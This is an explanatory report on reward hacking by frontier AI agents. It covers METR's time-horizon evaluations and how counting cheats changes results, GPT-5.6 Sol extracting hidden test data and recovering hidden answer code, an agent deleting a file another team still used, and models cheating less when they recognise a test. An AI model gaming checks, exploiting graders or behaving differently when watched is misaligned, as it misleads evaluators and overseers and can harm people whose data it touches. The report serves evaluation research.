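METR uses transcript review to protect a measure called the time horizon. It gives models tasks that people have also done and measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

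In 2025, METR's staff detected cheating by reading high-scoring runs and using other models to flag suspicious ones, according to PulseAugur's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. High-scoring runs are a sensible place to start because successful cheating raises the score. That October, METR released MALT, a set of manually reviewed transcripts with natural and deliberately prompted examples of behaviour that undermines an evaluation, according to Longterm Wiki. Developers can use collections like this to test monitors for such behaviour.

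METR also repairs the tasks. When it expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it changed 53 of the old ones and removed 15, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to game or the scoring contained errors.

Those repairs did not stop OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from cheating. METR (2026) tested the model in June and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run with the same standard agent software. METR considers it cheating to exploit bugs in the environment or use strategies that a task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about the hidden tests. In another, it recovered hidden source code that described the expected answer.

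METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

How the evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, passes three honestly, passes five by cheating and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if the evaluator drops them and 80% if they count as successes. The first treatment puts the model below the 50% line, and the other two put it above. Few other results constrain the curve at long task lengths, because only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reports.

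Each treatment also depends on an assumption that is probably false. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, but Opus 4.8 apparently solved most of the tasks in Cursor's audit when it had to work honestly. Counting it as a success assumes the model could always have done so. Leaving it out assumes the remaining attempts are typical, but agents in several studies took more shortcuts on harder tasks, so the tasks that remain may be easier. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheats removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

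METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The standard figure depends on catching every cheat and on the assumption about what the model could have done, and its interval covers only statistical uncertainty. METR judged that the model was not far beyond its contemporaries, but based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Closing each loophole and running the task again, as Cursor did, would be a cleaner solution, but it is harder for METR because the loopholes differ from task to task.

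The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says the review did not change the account's conclusions or tone, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

GPT-5.6 Sol was an extreme case of a wider problem. METR's May report found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was easy to see. It says it could become more worried if later models show much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it.

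By November METR had a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evaluations of public models, and its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks should give the time-horizon curve more data. METR's own researchers scored some of the open-ended work. They had models design new AI evaluations and judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks have no hidden test suite for a model to extract, but staff time limits how many METR can score.

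### Why current rates disagree

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of model behaviour in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports how often an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a grader that checked only the free space would have accepted.

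Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Older or less carefully trained models can cheat far more often. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, cheated in 62.8% of runs.

Some of the same models have very different rates on other tests. The table compares Gray Swan's results, as reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), with the share of Agents' Last Exam tasks on which value tracing found gaming, and with results from an unfinished benchmark that peralice helps to develop. That benchmark is mostly honeypots, tasks with a tempting shortcut planted in them.

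| Model | Gray Swan | Value tracing | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% | About 30% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Not tested | About 10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 43.3% | Not tested |

Gray Swan and the value-tracing study both found that Grok 4.7 games its tasks far more often than Opus 5.5, which is some evidence of a real difference between the models. But a low rate on one set of tasks does not carry over to another. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 tied on Gray Swan's scenarios, yet Opus cheated about three times as often on the honeypots. Fable also cheated on a Terminal-Bench task with real flaws in its grader, and peralice tentatively concludes that Fable exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

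Some models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In one honeypot, peralice added a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used one environment, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint about what the evaluator wanted. But if the effect is real, a model's cheating rate on tests it can recognise would understate how often it cheats in ordinary work.

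### Telling agents not to cheat

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) tested how instructions affect cheating. In the study, 22 models attempted 23 security tasks under three prompts, and the researchers audited all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they honestly solved only 26.1% of attempts. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

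The study's overall measure of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt. Eight models still produced passes by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more often after a warning. With only one attempt at each task under each prompt, one or two extra cases could account for a small increase. These four increases are therefore weak evidence until the tests are repeated.

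These results fit the experiment with planted solution files, where specific prohibitions also worked much better than a general warning. A prohibition works best on the method it names, and an agent may then try another, so evaluators still need to seal the environment and read the transcripts.

Jain found that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping, a common instruction for agents that run unattended. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often it observes cheating. Two evaluators can therefore report different cheating rates for the same model on the same tasks if their prompts differ, which makes a rate hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.
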